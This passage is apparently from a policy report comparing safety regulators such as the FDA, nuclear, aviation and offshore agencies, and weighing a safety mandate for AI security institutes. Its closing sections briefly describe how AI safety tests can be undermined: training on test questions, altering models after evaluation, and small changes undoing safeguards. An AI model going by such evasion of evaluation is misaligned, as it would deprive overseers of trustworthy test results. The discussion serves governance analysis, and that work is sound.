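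FDA officials know they are more likely to get into trouble for approving a harmful drug than for delaying or rejecting a useful one. Starting in 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for more evidence about thalidomide, which kept it off the American market. President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals, but he couldn't find one about a failure to approve a drug.

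Suppose a new heart drug would save 2,000 lives a year, but has a 5% chance of a hidden danger that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. Six more months of review would have a 50% chance of finding the danger if it exists, so the delay would prevent 250 deaths on average. But if the drug is safe, which is 95% likely, 1,000 people would die waiting for it, an average of 950 deaths. The FDA should approve this drug now. If the drug were a painkiller with good alternatives, few people would die waiting and the extra review would be worthwhile. An official who mainly wanted to avoid blame would order the review in both cases.

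Patients can make delays visible if they organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon loosened its rules. People with AIDS knew that they were waiting, and many of them knew each other, which isn't true of most patients. Sun and Philipson point out in *Cost of Caution* (2010) that public discussion of slow reviews had mostly been about what they cost companies, not how they affected the patients who stood to benefit.

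### Company fees and deadlines

In the 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers, so companies that had spent millions of dollars on a drug had to wait for it to review their applications. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2006) argues that hiring enough reviewers would have cost far less than the investments the shortage was holding up.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire several hundred more people. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of important new drugs within six months and 90% of the rest within 12 months. Congress and the agency cut the 12-month limit to 10 months from 1997. The fee for a full application now exceeds $4 million. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still can't sell the drug, whereas an AI developer could release its model if the government missed the 30-day limit in the American AI Security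 Act.

The average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. That was still longer than Congress's deadline, partly because each deadline covers only one round of review, and many companies have to answer questions and go through another round.

Critics said the fees made the FDA dangerously dependent on the companies it judged, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, which gives some protection against this. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. The agency as a whole therefore has more reason to worry about displeasing the industry than a reviewer has to worry about displeasing one company.

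For its first ten years, the law also let the FDA spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs it had already approved.

The rate of withdrawals for safety reasons hardly changed overall. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the law and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it. With so few withdrawals, the auditors could easily have missed a real change, and there had been less time for problems with the newer drugs to emerge.

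### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, examined FDA approval dates since 1950 for drugs with new active ingredients. After the FDA became subject to review deadlines, approvals bunched up in the weeks before them.

They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline drugs. For example, if companies withdrew 2% of the other drugs, they would withdraw about 10% of the deadline drugs. This estimate was very imprecise because there were few withdrawals, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high for the deadline drugs.

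Drugs approved after the deadline had fewer problems than those approved just before it, which suggests that reviewers under time pressure let some problems through. If the difference arose only because riskier drugs take longer to review, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems. However, the late drugs may also have been safer because companies used the extra months to answer questions.

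In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, FDA staff said that its data contained errors about individual drugs, and that the link with safety problems was no longer statistically significant when they used the FDA's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and replied that the pattern remained. In 2012, Carpenter and another group reported similar results using a wider range of safety problems.

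The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established, but the size of the safety effect is much less certain. The study compared drugs approved at different points in the review, not the total harm before and after the 1992 law, so it doesn't show that the law made drugs more dangerous overall.

The law introduced new reviewers and deadlines at the same time, so improvements due to the reviewers can be mistaken for effects of the deadlines. In a 2008 study, Carpenter and colleagues argued that the FDA could be just as efficient by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" (quoted in Psychiatric Times). Carpenter had found in earlier research that reviews got faster as the number of reviewers grew, regardless of who paid them.

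### Vioxx and the staff who monitored marketed drugs

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999, just before its six-month deadline. In 2000 a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller. Merck suggested that the older drug was protecting people's hearts. The FDA couldn't order a company to change a drug's label, so it had to negotiate with Merck, and doctors didn't get a warning about the heart attacks until April 2002. By the time Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger, about 20 million Americans had taken it.

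David Graham worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, which monitored drugs on the market. He had found in a health insurer's records that high doses of Vioxx greatly raised the risk of heart attacks. Before the drug was withdrawn, managers pressed him to soften his conclusions. In November 2004 he told a Senate committee that the FDA was "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx".

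Graham's explanation was that his office could only advise. The Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, also decided whether to restrict or withdraw it, so its staff had to admit that they might have made a mistake before the FDA could correct it. Both offices also belonged to the same centre, whose director was responsible for meeting the review deadlines. FDA managers answered that the dispute had been an ordinary scientific argument about uncertain data. But in a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, about two-thirds of the FDA drug reviewers who responded had little or no confidence in the agency's monitoring of marketed drugs.

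Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a separate centre inside the FDA, with its own power to act on marketed drugs. Other reformers wanted an independent board outside the agency, like the one that investigates air accidents. In 2006 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, opposed a separate centre. It thought the FDA had to judge risks and benefits together throughout the drug's life, and recommended giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval.

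The committee had a good point, because an office that considered only injuries might remove a drug that was still the best treatment for some patients. But joint authority requires the safety office to have enough staff and standing to win an argument.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies after approval, allowed more of the fees to pay for monitoring, and told the agency to build a system for searching medical records for signs of harm. It chose not to create a separate centre. The new powers would have greatly shortened the two-year argument over the Vioxx label. The FDA later promised its safety office an equal voice.

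But an order to study a drug is useful only if the company obeys it. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. The delays matter most when the FDA has approved a drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, on the condition that the company later checks whether patients live longer.

### Counting the lives saved by speed

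In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to put the gains and losses from the 1992 law on the same scale. They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the law, then used sales to estimate what the extra time was worth to patients and companies. The total was $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 per life-year. Their earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), put the low end of the range at 180,000 life-years.

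To estimate the losses, Philipson and colleagues added up the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. The total was at most about 56,000 life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even on those assumptions, the gain was more than twice the loss.

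The two figures measure different things, however. The researchers converted money, including company profits, into life-years rather than counting people who had lived longer. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary from the economists' own research organisation, notes that the method relied only on sales and on the dates of approvals and withdrawals. Sales are an imperfect measure of benefit to patients, because some drugs are worth far more to them than their price and advertising persuades people to buy others that do little for them.

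The upper bound on the losses may also be too low, because it was based on deaths reported to the FDA. Doctors don't report most of the harm that drugs do, partly because they can't tell which heart attacks a painkiller caused. Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and strokes in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of the victims had probably died. His lowest figures imply about 26,400 deaths. If each person lost ten years, Vioxx users alone lost 264,000 life-years, which is nearly five times the upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs and could cancel the whole gain.

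Not all of that loss would be attributed to the law, since the FDA might have approved Vioxx even after a slow review. But if the review had taken as long as the 1991 average, the agency would have seen the 2000 trial before it decided. The result of the calculation therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm from this one drug a slower review would have prevented.

A writer at Bioethics Today objects that the people who gained life-years were not the people who lost them. Someone with mild arthritis who died from taking Vioxx did not benefit from another patient's faster cancer treatment. This is a good reason to save the fastest reviews for drugs that treat patients with few other options, as the two sets of deadlines were partly meant to do. It doesn't show that the FDA should be slow with every drug.

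### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, promising recipients a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, a drug qualified if it met one of five priorities. Three concerned medical need, and the other two were affordability and moving production to the United States.

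Companies could submit parts of an application early and had more frequent contact with FDA staff. The reviewers' recommendation then went to a council of senior officials, who discussed it with the agency's leaders. The relevant FDA centre still formally made the final decision, under the same legal standards as for any other drug.

The first approval, in December 2025, was for a version of the antibiotic Augmentin that the FDA had first approved in 2002. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that by March 2026 the agency had approved four products within two months and rejected one. The strongest case for the scheme was a combination of two Johnson & Johnson drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The combination had cut the risk of death by 54% in a trial, so months of waiting would have led to more deaths.

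Critics doubted that reviewers could reanalyse a full set of trials so quickly. Peter Stein, who used to run the Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Nobody outside the agency could tell exactly how it chose the drugs. Some of the companies had agreed to President Donald Trump's demands for lower prices, which led to suspicions of favouritism. Lower prices don't affect how long it takes to check whether a drug is safe, though they may be good for patients.

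Sanofi reportedly asked to give up its voucher for the diabetes drug Tzield after Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, interfered in its review. Her successor confirmed the interference in a June 2026 memo, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*.

The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. On 12 November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the scheme, that the council had become inactive, and that career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting. *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* reports that the FDA told BioSpace the work was "ongoing". By then the agency had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several at least eight months early.

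It is too soon to say whether the fast reviews missed anything, since Merck sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it. There may never be a clear answer. If companies eventually withdraw these drugs at the usual rate of about 3.5%, there is a 65% chance that all 12 will stay on the market. If the fast reviews tripled that rate, the chance would still be 26%. Several of the 12 were also new doses or uses of drugs that doctors already knew well, so they were probably safer.

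### Fewer reviewers

The FDA has lost about 20% of its employees since Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). The agency said it lost a fifth of its review staff in 2025 alone (Gingery, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*, 2026). The government did the opposite of what Carpenter had recommended, which was more staff and less reliance on deadlines.

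So far the number of decisions has held up surprisingly well. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) found that the FDA met nearly all its deadlines for novel products in 2025. The agency approved 56 new treatments that year, compared with 59 in 2024, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it made 79 decisions, down from 85 a year earlier, but approved 26 novel products, up from 19.

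Those figures come from BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026), in which the consultant Steven Grossman warns that approvals lag behind changes at the agency. Reviewers may have hurried to finish their pending applications before leaving. The counts also don't show how carefully the remaining staff checked each drug, and if they missed a problem, patients may not find out for years.

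The FDA has been trying to rehire. In June 2026 it wanted about 2,200 people and had secured 600, and in November it still had more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). IBTimes UK's *Trump's FDA Pick Heidi Overton Collapses Before Senate Vote* reports that senior scientists responsible for drug safety have also left since April. Companies notice at once when a review is late, but they have little reason to complain if nobody is studying reports of side effects.

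The agency also has no permanent leader. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, on 17 November, after senators questioned whether she would stand up to Trump. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time at the start of December, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no full-time head for the rest of Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026). The FDA began negotiating its next set of targets with the industry in 2025, and Congress has to renew the company fees by the end of September 2027.

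## What the organisations have in common and where they differ

The table compares the bodies covered so far, as they stand in December 2026 or as they were in the years shown.

| Body | Mandate | Placement | Powers | Funding | Publication | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Safety | Ministry that also promotes AI | Tests models; access voluntary | £66m a year | Publishes, with no legal right to | Found flaws before release; lost access for 17 days |
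| US centre for AI testing | Dual, or nearly | Standards agency in the Commerce Department | Tests models; access voluntary | $10m a year from Congress | Officials reportedly halted it in June 2026, with exceptions | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026; little visible effect |
| EU AI Office | Dual | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act with the Commission | Commission's digital budget | No separate right | First demands for information in August 2026 |
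| Australian AI Safety Institute | Safety | Industry department, beside the promoter | Tests and advises | About A$7.5m a year | No separate right | Too new to judge |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, to 1975 | Dual | One agency for both jobs | Regulator | Congress | Development managers censored findings | Found a cooling hazard and played it down |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety, now worded as "enabling" safe use | Separate commission | Regulator | Congress and fees | Public hearings; more exemptions since 2026 | Three Mile Island in its fifth year; no large reactor has melted down since |
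| INPO (US nuclear industry) | Safety | Utilities' own body | Inspects and grades | Member companies | Grades confidential | Plants far more reliable; missed the fault at Davis-Besse |
| Japan's NISA, 2001–12 | Safety | Ministry that promoted nuclear power | Regulator | Same ministry | Published TEPCO's falsifications two years after the tip-off | Knew of the tsunami research 18 months before Fukushima |
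| Japan's NRA | Safety | Outside the promoting ministry | Regulator | State budget | Commissioners decide | Refused a restart in 2024; very slow reviews |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Safety first, plus a duty to encourage aviation | Transportation Department | Regulator; also runs air traffic control | Congress | Keeps volunteered data secret | Very few airline deaths; 737 MAX and Washington crashes |
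| US National Transportation Safety Board | Safety | Separate agency since 1975 | Investigates and recommends | Own budget | Votes on findings in public | Recipients act on over four in five recommendations |
| NASA's aviation reporting system | Safety | Agency with no power over pilots | None | FAA | Publishes anonymous reports | Tens of thousands of reports a year |
| British offshore regulator, from 1991 | Safety | Outside the energy department | Accepts or refuses safety cases | Own budget | Publishes inspection findings | No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha |
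| Norwegian offshore regulator | Resources and safety to 2004, then safety | One agency, then a separate one | Regulator | State budget | Published 28 breaches at Snorre A | 24 years without a large platform disaster before the split |
| US Minerals Management Service, 1982–2010 | Leasing, revenue and safety | Interior Department | Regulator | Congress | No separate right | Few large spills, then Deepwater Horizon |
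| US offshore safety bureau, 2011–26 | Safety | Same department, separate director | Regulator | Own budget | No separate right | Old weaknesses remained |
| US Marine Minerals Administration, from July 2026 | Leasing and safety | Interior Department | Regulator | Congress | No separate right | Too new to judge |
| SUBSAFE | Safety | Inside the Navy | Can stop a submarine's certification | Navy | Internal records | No certified submarine lost |
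| Naval Reactors | Development and safety | Navy and Energy Department | Controls design and operating rules | Both parents | Mostly internal | No reactor accident in 5,500 reactor-years to 2003 |
| NASA's shuttle safety staff, to 2003 | Safety | Inside NASA | Advice | Mostly the programmes they checked | Internal | Said little before either shuttle loss |
| NASA's technical authorities, since 2006 | Safety and technical standards | Inside NASA, beside the programmes | Can object; the administrator decides | Outside programme budgets | Internal | Administrator overruled them in 2006; Starliner |
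| US Food and Drug Administration | Safe, effective drugs and prompt review | Health department | Regulator | Congress and company fees | Managers pressed a scientist to soften findings on Vioxx | Faster reviews; disputed effect on safety |

### What recurs

In the organisations with better records, specialists could usually stop or expose dangerous work without being held responsible for the delay or expense. Navy engineers don't have to answer for a late submarine, and air accident investigators don't pay for the equipment they recommend. Experience also mattered. Naval Reactors keeps its directors for years, whereas most NISA officials soon moved to other jobs.

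In most of the failures, someone had seen the danger beforehand. Researchers in Idaho watched emergency coolant flow out of a model reactor, an NRC inspector spent months on the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse, and a Boeing test pilot struggled with MCAS in a simulator. Some of these warnings reached managers with a schedule to keep, and others never left the company. The Minerals Management Service, by contrast, seems to have had too little expertise to notice the gaps in its own rules on testing wells, and a safety mandate would not have given it more engineers.

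The evidence for structural separation is weaker. The NRC was a separate regulator when the core melted at Three Mile Island, and the separate American offshore bureau kept many of its predecessor's faults. Norway went 24 years without a large platform disaster while one agency managed both oil resources and safety.

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme is only a partial exception to the case for separation, because the Navy made one group responsible for technical requirements and another for cost and schedule, within the same organisation. Naval Reactors combines these responsibilities, so it is a real exception, though it has no industry to promote.

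The evaluators without powers did best when a regulator was ready to act on their findings. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but the owner's executives left only after the NRC shut it down. The accident investigators' warning about the DC-10's cargo door achieved little because the FAA accepted a voluntary repair. The British and American AI institutes have no domestic regulator of frontier models to act on their findings, and Australia has only promised to create such a regulator.

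### Why a measured goal crowds out an unmeasured one

An agency can neglect safety without being corrupt or incompetent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker will make some effort for a fixed salary. A bonus increases that effort but also shifts it towards whatever earns the bonus. One of their examples is a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking when pay depends on test scores.

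Suppose an agency has two officials, who issue drilling permits and look for hazards that nobody has noticed. Congress can count the permits, but it can't tell how hard the officials looked for hazards. Each official earns a fixed salary and splits a 40-hour week equally between the two tasks, so together they spend 40 hours on each. For simplicity, suppose also that the value of their work is the product of these two totals, which makes each task worthless without the other. The value is then 40 × 40, or 1,600.

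Congress then rewards the officials for permits. Each now works 50 hours a week, more than before, all on permits. The measured work rises from 40 hours to 100, but the value of their work falls to zero (100 × 0). Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential and workers can move effort freely between tasks, the employer should pay a fixed salary with no bonus.

Usually, extra work on one task only partly displaces work on the other. If the measure is accurate, the best reward for the measured task is then its value minus the value of the work it displaces. If an hour on permits is worth $30 and displaces half an hour of hazard work worth $40 an hour, the reward should be $30 − $20, or $10. If the hazard work is worth $80 an hour, the reward should be −$10, meaning Congress should discourage extra time on permits. But if studying permit applications makes it easier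 to find hazards, the reward should be more than $30.

The model also supports separating the two jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another. If one official earns a bonus for 50 hours of permit work while the other spends 40 salaried hours on hazards, the value is 50 × 40, or 2,000, which is more than the original 1,600, leaving aside the cost of the bonus. However, if the second official loses ten hours a week getting information from the first, the value drops to 1,500, and the agency would have done better to keep the jobs together.

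This kind of separation depends on what the employer can measure, not on which tasks promote the industry. A regulator with no promotional mandate still has to issue licences promptly, and its speed is easy to measure. The FDA isn't supposed to help companies sell drugs, but its approvals still clustered before its deadlines.

### Agencies with several goals

Civil servants rarely earn a bonus for each permit, so the model needs some adjustment for government. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, writes that Congress can reward or punish an agency through its budget, its jurisdiction and unpleasant hearings, though these take more effort than adjusting an employee's pay. He predicts that agencies will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency's staff want what Congress wants and no company has captured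 them. Preventing rare accidents is often such a goal.

Biber also shows that hardly any agency has a single goal. Every American federal agency must consider the environment, limit paperwork and release information to the public, whatever its main job. Ranking the goals, as Congress did for the FAA in 1996, doesn't settle every question. The National Park Service has to put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment, but it still has to decide how many roads and hotels are too many.

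According to Biber, Congress has several remedies, all with drawbacks. It can make the difficult decisions itself, but it created the agency to avoid that work. It can split the agency, which is hard if the tasks depend on each other. Or it can order the agency to find better ways to measure the neglected goal, which staff may resist if they joined to pursue the other goal.

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, tested whether regulators with other jobs perform worse. He used scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He took the part of each score that measured whether the programme had met its goals, on a scale of 0 to 100, and combined the results for 144 agencies.

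Thirty-eight of these agencies ran at least one regulatory programme and one non-regulatory one. They scored 47.9 on average, compared with 56.9 for the other 106. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for funding and for either the agency's political leaning or its department. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap a great deal. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random agency from the 38 would outscore a random one from the 106 about 37% of the time.

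Carrigan's more detailed results don't fit the usual explanation that multi-purpose agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work. These agencies' regulatory programmes scored 49.0 on average, and their other programmes 48.2. Their staff were slightly less likely to strongly agree that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals (29%, compared with about 32% elsewhere), but this explained only part of the gap in scores between multi-purpose agencies and others.

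The study has several weaknesses as evidence about safety. The scores measured progress towards official goals and didn't measure accidents. Agencies with a conservative reputation scored much higher, perhaps because the examiners worked for a Republican president, though Carrigan adjusted for this. Of the 106 agencies in the comparison group, 95 didn't regulate and only 11 were pure regulators. Those 11 did well, averaging 63.3, but they are too few to prove much.

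It is also uncertain how much the study shows about dual mandates. An agency could count as multi-purpose because it gave out research grants, which needn't conflict with regulation. Carrigan also compared different agencies rather than the same agencies before and after a split, so a government can't use the 9.5 points to predict what it would gain by separating safety from promotion.

Carrigan's later paper, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), uses a mathematical model to show that one agency can do better than two if the tasks require coordination, and he doesn't conclude that governments should always separate them. The need for coordination grows in the same situations where conflicting goals do the most damage.

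Congress faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, as Carrigan recounts. The Federal Reserve both set monetary policy and supervised banks. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed's knowledge of banks made it uniquely qualified to supervise them. Critics feared it would use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own supervisory mistakes. Congress let the Fed keep both jobs but created a vice chairman for supervision. It also moved consumer protection from several agencies into a new bureau with no other purpose.

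An agency's priorities can also change while its structure stays the same. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* examines the annual reports of three American bank regulators from the 1960s to 2006 and finds that the regulators' attention to consumer protection rose and fell with politics, financial crises and each agency's own history. The paper presents this as a reason to doubt that structure has been an important cause of regulatory failure. The evidence on political pressure at the Minerals Management Service is consistent with that view.

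### Giving another agency a voice

A government can also keep an agency intact and let another agency argue for the goal it neglects. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman described this in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005). In Biber's account of their model, the second agency comments on the first one's decisions. Its comments have little or no legal force, but they can persuade the first agency and press it to measure what it has been ignoring. The air accident investigators work much like this, with the advantage that the government must respond to the recommendations they make to the FAA.

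In a stronger version, the second agency can block the first. The White House budget office, for example, reviews other agencies' regulations for economic efficiency, and the Fish and Wildlife Service checks that federal projects won't drive endangered species to extinction. Biber expects this to work better than comments alone, but the White House review takes up the president's time and the wildlife checks encourage lawsuits.

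Hydropower provides some evidence about the weaker version, a right to comment. Fish and wildlife agencies make recommendations when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission renews a dam's licence. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) analyses 933 such recommendations on 72 projects between 1980 and 1996. A new law, the Electric Consumers Protection Act, substantially changed how the commission decided on them, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. This suggests that a right to comment has more effect if the law also tells the deciding agency how to treat the comments.

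### Who does the checking

Governments also have to decide how much checking to leave to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) covers nine kinds of audit, nearly all in the United States, including those of airliners, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, and cyber security at nuclear plants. For each, it examines who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

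Public bodies did more of this work when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, when the risks were uncertain, when the checks were expensive or involved sensitive information, and when a few firms dominated the industry. In aviation, they were heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the government only supervised the auditors.

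Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They suggest that private firms under public supervision could do more of the tests that don't need this access, and more of the audits of a developer's management and security. They roughly estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for its share of the work. The EU AI Office had just over 40 people in its safety unit this year.

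The study describes who does audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work. The researchers assume that audits are more likely to work if the auditor's strengths match the industry's risks. Aviation is a reason for caution, because Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX despite the government's heavy involvement in certification. Some of the measures are also crude. For instance, the researchers judged public concern about an industry's risks by counting Google News results.

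### Testing the comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and argues that a comparison can be useful without a close match. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is worth knowing why. This is a reply to critics, who often object that other industries are too different from AI to offer any lessons. A harder problem is that it is often unclear what caused improvements in the older industries.

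The evidence on separating safety regulation from promotion or resource management comes from only five cases: American and Japanese nuclear power, and British, Norwegian and American offshore oil. Even if separation made no difference and each case had an even chance of looking like a success, at least four of the five would look like successes about 19% of the time.

Three of the five separations followed disasters, which also led to other changes. Norway is the most useful case because it had no recent disaster. But its safety record was already good and its oil minister already had no authority over safety, so the separation could make little visible difference.

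Technology was improving at the same time, most obviously in aviation, and may explain part of the fall in accidents over several decades. The gap between American and European offshore death rates is more informative than that fall because it comes from a single period. Carrigan's study has the same advantage.

Inquiries create another distortion. After a disaster, investigators search an agency's files and usually find a warning that somebody ignored. Hardly anyone searches as thoroughly otherwise. If nine in ten agencies are ignoring some warning at any given time, finding one after an accident reveals little about why the accident happened. Routine audits, such as those of the American offshore inspectors, are less prone to this problem because they also take place when nothing has gone wrong.

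A regulator's success is also easier to detect where accidents are frequent. If a new regulator halves the accident rate, researchers have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance threshold, once enough time has passed for about 20 accidents at the old rate. That takes about 20 years in an industry that had one serious accident a year, and about 200 years in an industry that had one every decade. Aviation and medicines therefore provide better evidence than nuclear power, and their regulators may seem more successful partly for that reason.

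## Arguments for and against a safety mandate for an AI institute

Experience in older industries gives only modest support for separating safety from promotion, so the case for a safety mandate also has to rest on arguments about AI itself. The best argument is that people will more readily believe an institute that gains nothing when AI spreads. The best objection is that a safety body has little reason to consider the benefits lost to delay. This is a serious problem for a regulator, but a smaller one for an institute that can only test and report.

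### Arguments in favour

The Deepwater Horizon commission thought that promotion had taken priority over safety in American offshore drilling. The multitask model predicts the same for an AI institute with a dual mandate, because ministers could count the firms it had helped but not the accidents it had prevented. However, the FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that safety can lose priority even at a body without a promotional mandate.

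Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the British institute against funding other people's research or leading the use of AI in public services, because either would overstretch its technical staff. An engineer who spends a month helping a ministry install a chatbot can't spend that month testing a model. In a small institute, overstretching the staff is probably a bigger danger than a conflict of interest.

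The argument about credibility starts from the weakness of companies' own tests. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) says governments needed credible outside evaluations because these tests were not enough for proper oversight. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) draws on interviews with dozens of people who work on AI evaluation. Many said that current practice suited companies better than regulators or the public, because companies concentrate on performance and on risks to their reputation. An institute with orders to promote AI would have some of the same reasons to overlook safety problems.

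A safety body has a stake too, because its budget tends to grow when people are frightened. AFP reported the British institute's extra £120 million alongside a series of incidents that had put pressure on governments, so a sceptic could suspect the institute of exaggerating the risks. Its best defence is to publish reassuring results as readily as alarming ones. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) mentions one reassuring result, a 2024 RAND study suggesting that chatbots might give an unskilled person no more help in building a weapon than the internet already did. An institute that had reported such a result would be easier to believe if it later reported the opposite.

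Governments also need their own experts, as the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued at the institute's founding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* adds that developers know much more than governments do, which makes rules harder to enforce. This is hard to dispute, but it is a reason to hire engineers, not to give them a safety mandate. The American centre has experts too. The mandate affects which questions the experts work on.

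### Whether trust speeds adoption

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee writes that AI will not spread through the British economy unless people trust it, and HM Treasury expects spending on AI security to help drive adoption. Brookings makes the same argument for the United States, where it thinks untested models will scare away customers. If they are right, a safety mandate also promotes AI adoption, and the goals of safety and adoption conflict much less than critics fear.

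The claim is plausible but unproven. The committee assumes it, and Brookings gives no figures on lost customers. The committee also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to spread faster because they are cheap and easy to get, even though they are hard to control after release. People who choose a model for those reasons don't seem to need a safety test before they use it.

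Surveys that ask firms why they don't use AI can test the claim that an institute's safety work encourages adoption only if they separate the possible reasons. Checking whether a model helps terrorists won't persuade a firm that has no use for AI or nobody who can install it. A firm worried about wrong answers or leaked customer data might be persuaded, but only if the institute tested for those things. The British and American institutes mostly study hacking, weapons and weak safeguards, which threaten the public more than the buyer.

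NIST's work on facial recognition is closer to what buyers want. Since 2017 NIST has tested the algorithms that developers submit and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. Brookings would like similar tests for general AI models. Such rankings could well increase sales, but an institute could publish them without a safety mandate.

The harm AI can do to people who haven't bought it is a better reason for a safety mandate. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. AFP's account suggests that the websites' owners had to act whether or not they used AI. Customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers, so a government that justified its institute only as a way to increase AI adoption would have little reason to fund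 tests that protect strangers.

### Arguments against

One objection is that the tests aren't good enough to justify an organisation devoted to them. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says Congress can't simply pay the American centre to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in a proposal by OpenAI, which explained how federal rules would override state laws in far more detail than how to measure a model's risks or set a threshold.

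In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute described some of the technical problems with testing AI models. A company can train its model on the test questions. It can also change the model after the test, so the public may use a different version from the one the government institute examined. Small changes can unexpectedly undo a model's safety features.

These problems are a better argument against safety certificates than against a safety mandate. Testers know a model can carry out a cyberattack if it does so in a test, but a failure may only mean that they prompted it badly. Today's tests can therefore justify a warning but can't show that a model is safe. Somebody has to improve the tests, and an institute that doesn't also have to promote AI firms is more likely to make that its priority.

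The *Washington Examiner* article proposes licensing private verifiers instead. They would monitor the most powerful models and report to the American centre at least twice a year, and a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a release. This would bring in some of the best independent testers, who now have only the access they can negotiate. But private verifiers would have to use the same immature tests, and if developers could choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers would face some of the pressure that Boeing's employees felt when they checked Boeing's aircraft.

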